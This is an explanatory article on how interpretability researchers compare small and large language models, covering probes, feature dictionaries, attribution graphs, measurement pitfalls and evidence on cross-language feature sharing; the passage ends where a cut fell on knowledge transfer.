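# Internal differences between small and large language models, and which of them cause gains in capability

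## What is compared when researchers look inside a small and a large language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Developers usually build these models in several sizes, from under a hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to hundreds of billions, and the larger ones generally do better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 scored 32.8, 46.7 and 51.1 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

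Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computation between a model's input and its output, have reported several internal differences that accompany these gains. Larger models reuse more of their internal patterns across languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports more overlap between translations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Larger models also represent more abstract properties of a text in a form that researchers can extract with a simple linear formula, and they divide broad concepts into narrower ones. They prepare some later words in advance, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that this ability increased with size across five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They may also chain more steps of inference before they write anything. The evidence is uneven, and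 no single report establishes whether the difference it describes helps to produce the larger model's abilities or only accompanies size.

### The parts of a model, and what grows

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and an unembedding step then turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

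Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as two parts. Attention moves information between positions: an attention head copies something from the vector of one token into the vector of a later one, and every layer runs many heads side by side. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately, through a large number of simple units called neurons. Neither part replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so that a running total travels up through the layers. This total is the residual stream. For one token position after layer $\ell$ it is

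$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention and the MLP of layer $k$ added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this sum as central to the field, because it lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions.

A larger model has a wider residual stream, with tens of thousands of dimensions where a small model may have hundreds, and it usually has more layers, heads and neurons. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues introduced a suite of models for research on scaling. The smallest has 70 million parameters, 6 layers, a width of 512 and 8 heads per layer. The largest has 12 billion parameters, 36 layers, a width of 5,120 and 40 heads per layer. The number of layers does not always rise with model size. The 1.0-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, fewer than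 the 24 in the 410-million-parameter model, but it is twice as wide.

An internal difference between a small and a large model may come from depth or width rather than from the total number of parameters. Depth limits how many steps a model can perform in sequence before it produces a word, and width limits how much information the residual stream can carry at once. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's developers compared a deep and a wide network, each with 9 billion parameters. The deep one averaged 52.0 on four benchmarks, against 50.8 for the wide one. The gap is small, but it shows that parameter count alone does not determine performance.

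Researchers also cannot compare the residual streams of two models coordinate by coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing any output. Coordinate 300 therefore has no fixed meaning and no particular counterpart in another model. Researchers instead take the same measure in each model separately and compare the results. The measure may be the accuracy of a classifier, the proportion of internal patterns that two translations of a paragraph share, or the change in the output when part of the model is switched off. A property is scale-linked if its measured value changes with model size.

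### One sentence through a model

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The output alone does not show whether the model got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or had memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin.

Researchers look for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a text) that represents one recognisable property of the input or of the coming output. For example, one pattern might be active whenever the text concerns Texas. Single neurons seldom match single features, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a likely reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if the features'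 directions overlap. Similarly, a sheet of paper has room for only two directions at right angles, but one can draw five arrows on it that point in clearly different directions. The overlap causes little confusion if only one feature is active at a time, but features interfere with each other when several are active at once.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activations. To test whether the stream at the word "Dallas" already encodes the state the city is in, a researcher would record the stream at one layer for a few hundred city names, label each city with its state, and fit a score $w \cdot x + b$ for every state, where $x$ is the recorded vector. If the correct state gets the highest score for cities outside the training set, the state is readable at that layer.

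Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. A feature dictionary avoids this limit by using an auxiliary network to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. Two kinds are the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations it receives, and the transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. In Hanna and Ameisen's notation, a transcoder turns the input $h$ into a list of feature values $z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$ and predicts the output as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Training pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary of 30 million features for Haiku, and on the Dallas prompt they found active groups of features that they labelled "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".

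A feature circuit, or attribution graph, connects such features from the prompt to the output and gives the strength of each influence. In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features strengthen "Texas" features, "capital" features strengthen a group of features that promote naming a capital, and the two routes meet at "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside these routes, so Haiku did some of both. However, the graph directly describes a replacement model from *Circuit Tracing*, in which dictionary features replace the MLPs, rather than Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

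Researchers test a hypothesis of this kind by changing something inside the model. In ablation, they switch off a feature or component and measure what changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes several versions, in which researchers set the activation to zero, to its average, to a random value or to the value it takes on another input. Lindsey and colleagues went further and pushed features to negative values. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

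Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another, to see whether the output changes to match. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the stored one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among the technique's many other names. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with features on the Dallas prompt. They replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

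Steering pushes a model towards a concept by adding a direction to its activations. When Lindsey and colleagues injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

### Decodable and used information

Information is decodable if a probe can read it, and used if changing it changes the model's behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with an extreme case, a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far in advance, although the task requires no planning. Likewise, a successful probe for "Texas" on the Dallas prompt would show only that Texas is represented in the residual stream. Replacing that representation with California's shows that the answer depends on it.

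A probe has ten times as many numbers to work with in a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions as in one of 512, so a property may be easier to decode from the larger model even if that model uses it no more than the smaller one does.

Interventions give better evidence, but they have problems too. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their natural strength to make Haiku produce synonyms when the prompt asked for antonyms, and ordinary text may never put a model in that state. A single intervention also can't show why a large model answers better than a small one. Even if it shows that the large model uses a property, the small model may use it just as well, and the property would then explain only how both models answer.

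### What else changes with size

Small and large models can differ in much more than size, as Gemma 2 shows. Google trained the 2-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion tokens, the 9-billion version on 8 trillion and the 27-billion version on 13 trillion. The two smaller models learned by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. The largest learned from the text itself. In a side experiment with 500 billion training tokens, a 2-billion model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks when it learned from a teacher and 60.3 when it learned from text. An internal difference between the smallest and the largest Gemma 2 could therefore come from the size, the amount of text or the use of a teacher. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar spread in training data for the next generation, from 2 trillion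 tokens for the 1-billion model to 14 trillion for the 27-billion one.

A model's parameter count depends on whether the embedding and unembedding tables are included. The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters, but only about 19 million are outside these tables. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the smaller number as the measure of size for most analyses.

Another variable is pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token of held-out text. Larger models usually reach a lower loss, so an internal property may correlate with size only because it depends on loss. But models of different sizes can reach the same loss. *Gemma 2* reports a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17 for both a 1-billion-parameter test model that learned from text and a 400-million-parameter one that learned from a teacher model. A property that depends only on loss should be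 the same in both models.

A difference between small and large models may appear only partway through training, so the result of a comparison can depend on when it is made. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models do better on tasks whose terms occur often in the training data. In models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, this correlation appeared after about 65,000 training steps, 45 per cent of the way through training. It was largely absent from smaller models.

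The mix of training data also matters. About 8 per cent of Llama 3's pre-training tokens are multilingual and 17 per cent are code, and a model trained on a different mix might well represent languages differently, whatever its size. The same data can also affect models of different sizes unequally. When Meta's developers included practice problems from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH at the end of pre-training, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0 per cent on GSM8K and 6.4 per cent on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved.

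Post-training comes last, when developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and to reason at length. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were post-trained mostly by distillation from larger models in the same family, while the flagship models went through a four-stage procedure. A sudden internal change between 14 and 32 billion parameters could therefore come from the different post-training rather than from the difference in size. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying the base models, which have had no post-training.

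### Why researchers compare within a family

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share a tokenizer, an architecture and most of their training data, which is why Hanna and Ameisen took all their models from one family, Qwen3. Between unrelated models, the larger may not be the more capable. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter base model beat the 72-billion-parameter base model of the previous generation, Qwen2.5, on 10 of 15 benchmarks, after training on twice as many tokens. A researcher who attributed the internal differences between those two models to size could mistake features of the weaker model for causes of greater capability.

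Four families recur in the research. The table leaves out the Qwen3 models that use only part of their parameters for each token.

| Family | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Pre-training tokens | Other differences between sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 6 to 36 | 8 to 40 | about 300B for each | learning rate |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 32, 80, 126 | 32, 64, 128 | about 15T for each | the 405B model helped to improve the smaller ones in post-training |
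| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 26, 42, 46 | 8, 16, 32 | 2T, 8T, 13T | distillation for 2B and 9B only |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 32B, six sizes | 28 to 64 | 16 to 64 | about 36T for each | post-training by distillation up to 14B |

Pythia offers the cleanest comparison because every size was trained on the same data in the same order. Its developers also published 154 checkpoints of each model, so researchers can compare a small model late in training with a large one early in training. However, the models are weak by later standards, and they were trained on an English collection, which makes them a poor choice for questions about other languages. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects and has closely spaced sizes, but its smaller post-trained models were distilled from larger ones, which makes comparisons between sizes less clean.

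All the models that public research has examined internally are far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, so any claim about today's strongest systems is an extrapolation. Most of the evidence comes from open models of up to about 70 billion parameters and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model released in October 2024. The reasons are partly practical. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a paper about test questions, reports that even 32-billion-parameter models were often difficult to work with on the available hardware. Looking inside a model also requires a feature dictionary for each model size. Hanna and Ameisen could test how Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model behaved but could not trace its circuits, because the transcoders they used only covered models of up to 14 billion parameters.

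## When is a measured difference produced by the measuring tool?

Researchers never apply exactly the same measuring tool to a small and a large model. A probe trained on the larger model has more weights to fit, and a feature dictionary trained on that model usually has a different size and a different error. The same layer number can also fall at a different relative depth. Layer 6 is the last layer of the smallest Pythia model but is a sixth of the way up the largest. Any of these mismatches can create an apparent difference between the models or hide a real one.

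### Probe capacity

Suppose a researcher has 4,000 statements and labels each one "true" or "false" by tossing a coin. The labels mean nothing, so no model can represent them. A linear probe may still fit them perfectly, depending on how wide the model is. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

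$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The result assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. The share of the $2^N$ possible labellings that are separable equals the probability that $N-1$ fair coin tosses produce fewer than $d$ heads.

In a model with a width of 5,120, the share is 1, because 3,999 tosses cannot produce 5,120 heads, so the probe can separate any labelling of the 4,000 statements. In a model with a width of 1,024, the tosses would have to produce fewer than 1,024 heads when about 2,000 are expected, and the chance of that is below 1 in $10^{200}$. The chance changes abruptly around a width of 2,000, half the number of statements, where it is one half. Real activations are not in general position, since they cluster along far fewer directions than the model has dimensions, and researchers usually penalise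 large probe weights. Both lower a probe's capacity, but a probe on a wider model still has more capacity.

Testing on held-out data solves this problem, because a probe that has memorised coin-toss labels gets only about half of new statements right, whatever the width. Held-out data helps less when the test set shares something with the training set that a probe could memorise. For example, if a collection contains ten statements about Lyon and most are true, a probe can learn to label statements about Lyon as true and do well on the held-out ones without detecting whether they are true.

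### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

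A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units were almost equally accurate on the real tags, scoring 97.2 and 97.3 per cent. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent and the other probe scored 92.8. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two scores, was therefore 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with the hidden layer.

Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order, which matters more for comparisons between models. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the probe using word identity as a shortcut, which is easier to read from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. Similarly, if a large model keeps word identity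 in a more readable form than a small one, a probe for some abstract property may score higher on the large model even though the property itself is no more clearly represented.

Selectivity is also biased. A probe that is already 97 per cent accurate can improve only a little, while its accuracy on the control task can keep rising as it gains dimensions, so a wider model could look less selective for purely arithmetical reasons. Using a smaller probe helps. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrict probes, did not reliably help.

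*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the logic of the control task. Its probe is a prompt to the language model rather than a separate classifier, and it reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that a representation may itself carry the information a random task needs, in which case a high control score is weak evidence about the probe. Low selectivity therefore doesn't settle whether the probe or the representation produced the result, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets it the same way.

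A control also has to test for the particular shortcut available in the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a written chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when a researcher patches them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by using only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average margin was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A control that assigned random labels to words would not have detected this shortcut.

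### Decoding from untrained networks

Held-out data and control tasks both test the probe. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, October 2026) extends this scrutiny to the network that the probe reads. The paper studies vision models rather than language models. Its main experiments use computer-drawn scenes in which the researchers know the exact positions of four people and two animals, which gives 12 numbers to decode.

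They begin with a strict definition of what a successful probe might lead one to believe. Let $f(x)$ be the vector that a network computes for an image $x$, and let $\tilde z(x)$ be the true factors, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The network is a *linear world model* of these factors if

$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2\,\|W\|_F^2,$$

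where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the factors and $\sigma^2$ is small. In words, the factors account for most of the variation in the network's activations. The rival hypothesis is that the network is a *kernel machine*, a rich and curved expansion of the input in which one can find the factors along some set of directions, although they make up only a small part of the whole. A linear probe succeeds in both cases.

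The second case requires no learning. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth factors, doubling the number of random features halves an upper bound on the error of a linear readout. In a simulation with two factors, decoding from a network with random weights became nearly perfect at a width of about 100 units.

The paper proposes three further tests to tell the hypotheses apart. *Reverse predictivity* runs the regression backwards to measure the share of the variance in the activations that the factors can predict. If a vector of 768 numbers contained the 12 factors and 756 unrelated numbers of equal variance, a probe would decode the factors perfectly, but reverse predictivity would be 12/768, or about 0.016. *Spectral concentration* measures whether the factors lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. *Out-of-distribution generalisation* checks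 whether a probe trained on images in one drawing style works on the same scenes in another. Low scores are evidence against a linear world model, but the tests cannot prove that one exists.

Pretrained networks fell between the two hypotheses. In DINOv3-B, a vision model from Meta, the factors predicted 18 per cent of the variance, compared with 2 per cent in an untrained copy. When the probe moved to the other drawing style, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions dropped from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. Training clearly added something that random features lack, but across all the models and datasets, the factors' share never exceeded 0.53 of its possible maximum.

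The comparison between three sizes of DINOv3 is the most directly relevant to claims about scale. Decoding accuracy in the table is $R^2$, the proportion of variance in the factors that the probe predicts.

| Model | Width | Decoding, trained | Decoding, untrained | Difference | Share of trained variance that the factors predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.257 |
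| DINOv3-B | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| DINOv3-L | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.169 |

The trained networks' scores for representing positions rose from 0.86 to 0.91 with size, but this rise can't be taken as evidence about learning, because the untrained networks improved by 0.29 over the same range of sizes. The smaller gain in the trained networks doesn't show that the larger ones learned less, since a score of 0.91 has little room to grow. Positions also account for a smaller share of the variance in the larger model, but they may matter just as much there if the model represents more other things. A probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, scored 0.995, higher than any of the networks.

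Even the untrained baseline's score depends on the probe's penalty on large weights. With a fixed penalty, the untrained DINOv3-B scored 0.33. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, it scored 0.66, while the trained network rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The untrained activations have far less variance, so the same penalty restrains their probe more strongly. Using one fixed penalty for two sizes of language model could cause the same problem.

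The new tests have weaknesses too. On a dataset of single shapes on a plain background, the factors predicted 61 per cent of the variance in an untrained DINOv3-B and only 9 per cent in the trained one, because a random network's representations of such simple images stay close to the images themselves and so vary mostly with the shape's position and size. In two of six comparisons, the winner depended on how the researchers encoded the factors. The variance-based tests also undervalue features that occupy weak or overlapping directions, which superposition suggests are common in language models. Kutluozen and colleagues expect the tests to apply unchanged to language models but did not try them there. Probing an untrained network of each size is the least demanding part of the method and the easiest to transfer.

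### Feature dictionaries

Researchers who use a feature dictionary instead of a probe also make choices that can affect the result. *Circuit Tracing* describes several dictionaries that Anthropic trained for each of two models, with 300,000 to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers chose these sizes, so the 30 million figure describes the dictionary, not Haiku itself.

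The loss used to train a dictionary also combines the error in reconstructing the model's activations with a penalty on active features. A coefficient sets the balance between them, and the same coefficient may not have the same effect in two models of different width. Dictionaries also differ in how much they fail to capture. When the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model replaced the model's MLPs, it reproduced the model's most likely next token on 50 per cent of a set of test prompts, and smaller dictionaries did worse. The set included only prompts that the model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. A difference in the number of active features between two models could therefore come from the size of the dictionary, the coefficient, or what the dictionary failed to capture.

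Measures of overlap have the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues compare translations by dividing the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. If a paragraph activates 100 features in English and 100 in French, and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. A larger dictionary might split 20 of the shared features into separate English and French ones (feature splitting). The overlap is then 40/160, or 0.25, although the model hasn't changed. Lindsey and colleagues also measure the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. This baseline corrects for dictionaries that are more active overall, but it does not detect splitting. They acknowledge that splitting makes their estimates of generalisation a lower bound. When researchers compare two models, each estimate may be too low by an unknown amount, so the difference between them could be too large or too small.

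The type of dictionary can change the apparent number of steps in a computation. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a small artificial network whose true computation is known. The transcoder could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps with the same output, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. The paper has only preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary one-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen used one-layer transcoders on Qwen3, so counting steps in their graphs and in Anthropic's would be a poor way to compare Qwen3 with Haiku.

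### The stated limits of attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the examples in their paper come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which their method succeeded. They call these examples existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in a particular context, and describe the sample as "undoubtedly" biased by what their tools can detect. Even a successful graph covers a small fraction of what the model does on that prompt, and they simplify it further for the published diagrams by grouping features by hand.

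Every graph leaves out part of the model's computation. Error nodes stand for the part of the activations that the dictionary could not reconstruct, and nobody can interpret them. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can follow information from one word to another but cannot explain why the model moved it. In the example where Haiku gives the opposite of "small", a crucial interaction between the "antonym" and "large" features seems to run through attention, and the graph does not show it.

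An absent feature is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Haiku did not plan or the dictionary had no feature for the word. If a smaller model showed such features in a quarter of poems, it might plan less often or have a worse dictionary. To compare the two models, a researcher would also need to know the method's success rate on each.

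Interventions give only limited protection against this kind of error. Anthropic's procedure holds activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, the direct effects agree with the graph by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that the graph is correct. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the procedure does not force to agree with the graph.

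### Layers, tokens, prompts and families

When two models have different numbers of layers, it isn't obvious which layers to compare. Researchers can match layers by relative depth, such as the middle layer of each model, or compare each model's best-scoring layer. The second option favours deeper models because their best score is picked from more layers. If all layers were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 6 layers would overstate the true score by about 1.3 points on average, and the best of 36 by about 2.1. Choosing the layer on separate data removes this overstatement. Scores that compare the two models' activations directly don't require choosing a property to probe, but they have other biases when the models' widths differ.

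A difference between tokenisers can look like a difference in mechanism. Anthropic's tokeniser marks capitals with a "Caps Lock" token. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, the prompt ends in "(N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG", which its tokeniser treats as the single token "dag". A model that had to output the remaining letters one by one would need a different circuit, whatever its size. This affects comparisons between model families, such as Haiku and Qwen3.

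The prompt also matters, because a small model may fail at a task for reasons unrelated to the property under study. To guard against this, Hanna and Ameisen used both instruction-style and plain-text prompts and ran extra experiments on base models. They also checked that models below 14 billion parameters could calculate how many dogs remained, even when the models chose the wrong verb and wrote "there are 1 dog". Without that check, poor arithmetic could have been mistaken for a lack of planning. As a comparison, they ablated random features and found that this occasionally harmed performance too.

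Even careful work on one model family supports claims only about that family. If size had no effect and there were no ties, five models would rank in order of size by chance once in 120 times, so a steady rise across five Qwen3 models is unlikely to be noise. But a sixth Qwen3 model would add little evidence that the same pattern holds in Llama or Claude. Results also vary by task. Hanna and Ameisen had less success with the Spanish articles *el* and *la* than with English *a* and *an*, and they found little long-range planning in rhyming couplets, although Lindsey and colleagues had reported it in Claude Haiku.

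### A checklist for claims that larger models have more of something

1. Which models did the researchers compare, and do their training data, post-training or tokenisers differ along with their size?
2. If the evidence comes from a probe, how many examples did it have for each dimension of the model, and was its penalty tuned separately for each size?
3. How well does the same probe do on an untrained network of each size, and on a control task designed around the most likely shortcut?
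4. If it comes from a dictionary, are the number of features, the number active per token and the reconstruction error similar in both models? Does the result survive a change of dictionary size?
5. How did the researchers match the layers, and did they choose the best layer on separate data?
6. Could the smaller model do the task at all, in a prompt format that suits it?
7. How many prompts did they try, and how many of those do they report?
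8. Does the trend appear in a second family and on a second task?
9. Does changing the property change the output in both models, or have the researchers only decoded it?

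## Do larger models share more features across languages?

The claim that larger models share more features across languages rests mainly on Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study traces one circuit in three languages to show how sharing works inside Haiku, then counts shared features in Haiku and in a smaller model. Only the count is evidence about whether sharing increases with size. Researchers have since looked for the same trend in open models, with mixed results.

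### One circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfinished sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Haiku completed each version with a word for "large" in the right language, and the three attribution graphs look very similar. Features for smallness and features for antonyms, both of which respond to text in many languages, together activate features for largeness. Other features detect the prompt's language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and determine the language of the answer.

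The groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning, which removes features with little effect on the answer. Haiku therefore activated mostly the same features in each language but relied on them to different degrees.

To test whether Haiku uses these features, the researchers swapped each part of the computation separately:

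- **The operation.** They suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The swap needed unnaturally strong activations, but the strength at which the answer changed was similar in all three languages.
- **The operand.** At the word "small", they replaced features for size with features for temperature from an English prompt about "hot". Haiku answered with the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt.
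- **The output language.** They replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language. Haiku still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

Features from an English prompt had the intended effect when swapped into French and Chinese prompts, which is good evidence that the model uses a shared circuit for the three languages. However, the swaps were tested on only one simple sentence in one model, so they can't show that a smaller model lacks this circuit.

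### How the overlap measure works

For a broader estimate, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. At each layer, they counted a feature as active if it fired anywhere in the paragraph, then calculated the overlap described earlier (intersection over union). If the English version activates 400 features and the French version 380, the overlap is 0.50 when they share 260 features and 0.13 when they share 90.

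Some overlap arises by chance. If every feature had the same probability $p$ of being active in a text, regardless of content, the expected overlap would be about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 when a tenth of the features are active and 0.11 when a fifth are. Real texts also share punctuation and common grammar, whatever their topic. The comparison with unrelated paragraphs measures how much overlap comes from these sources.

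In both models, overlap between translations was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This fits the idea that early layers turn tokens into concepts and late layers turn concepts back into tokens of a particular language.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that the overlap rises with the length of the text. The rise could come from features unrelated to meaning, such as those that track position in the text, or from the model building a fuller representation of the content as it reads. To test these explanations, Anthropic compared the first sentences of English and French paragraphs with the last sentences, which are about as long on average. Overlap between translations was higher for last sentences than for first sentences, while overlap between unrelated sentences was lower. Both results favour the second explanation, although Anthropic asks readers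 to treat them as preliminary.

If overlap depends on how much of a paragraph's meaning a model captures, a larger, more capable model could show more overlap than a smaller one even if both organise languages in the same way.

### Haiku and the smaller model

Translations of the same text activated more of the same features in Haiku than in the smaller model. The increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet. English and French texts contain many of the same names and word fragments, so spelling could account for some of their shared features, but it explains the overlap with Chinese less well.

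Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared across languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. The post does not specify the layer or the language pair, and the ratio also depends on how "proportion" is defined. In the example above, an increase from 90 to 260 shared features nearly triples the percentage of English features that recur in French, from 23 to 65 per cent, and nearly quadruples the intersection over union.

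The comparison involves only two models, each with its own feature dictionary, so feature splitting could make the reported difference too large or too small. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* that fair comparisons between languages require dictionaries trained on balanced multilingual text, because the features are otherwise biased towards the dominant language.

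The two Anthropic models may also differ in how much French and Chinese their training data contained. The result holds for these two models, but it can't isolate the effect of size.

### Verb agreement across model sizes

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) tested more models and looked for shared attention heads instead of shared features. The models had to make a present-tense verb agree with its subject. With the Spanish verb *meter* ("to put"), for instance, a model has to continue *yo met-* with *-o* and *tú met-* with *-es*.

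The researchers used activation patching on one head at a time, between prompts with different subjects. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two endings, the importance of the head is

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where "clean" is the run that supplied the activation and "corrupted" is the run that received it. A value of 1 means that this head alone restores the whole preference for the right ending, and 0 means that it has no effect. The similarity of two languages is the correlation between the absolute values of their scores across all heads in the model.

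In six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, languages shared attention heads to the extent that they required the same grammatical operation. The correlation between languages that mark subject-verb agreement averaged 0.59, with a wide spread. Languages such as Chinese and Swedish, which don't change the verb to agree with its subject, resembled them much less. In all six models, English resembled them more in the third person singular, where it adds an *-s*, than in other persons.

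Gidi and colleagues then compared sizes within families, using 16 languages. They tested five BLOOM models from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three Qwen2 models from 0.5 to 7 billion, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Similarity rose with size in some families and levelled off or changed only modestly in others. Greater accuracy in a language did not reliably go with greater similarity, and instruction tuning, a form of post-training, made no consistent difference to similarity.

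This result limits the Haiku finding without contradicting it. The agreement study covers attention heads and one narrow part of grammar, while the Haiku study covers MLP features and whole paragraphs. Gidi and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their measure leaves out any verbs that a larger model can conjugate and a smaller one can't. Larger models also have more heads, which may affect the correlation. Still, if size always increased sharing across languages, one would expect a clearer trend over five BLOOM models.

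### Does knowledge transfer better in larger models?

Anthropic suggests that shared features let a model learn something in one language and apply it in another. If larger models share more features, they should transfer more knowledge between languages.

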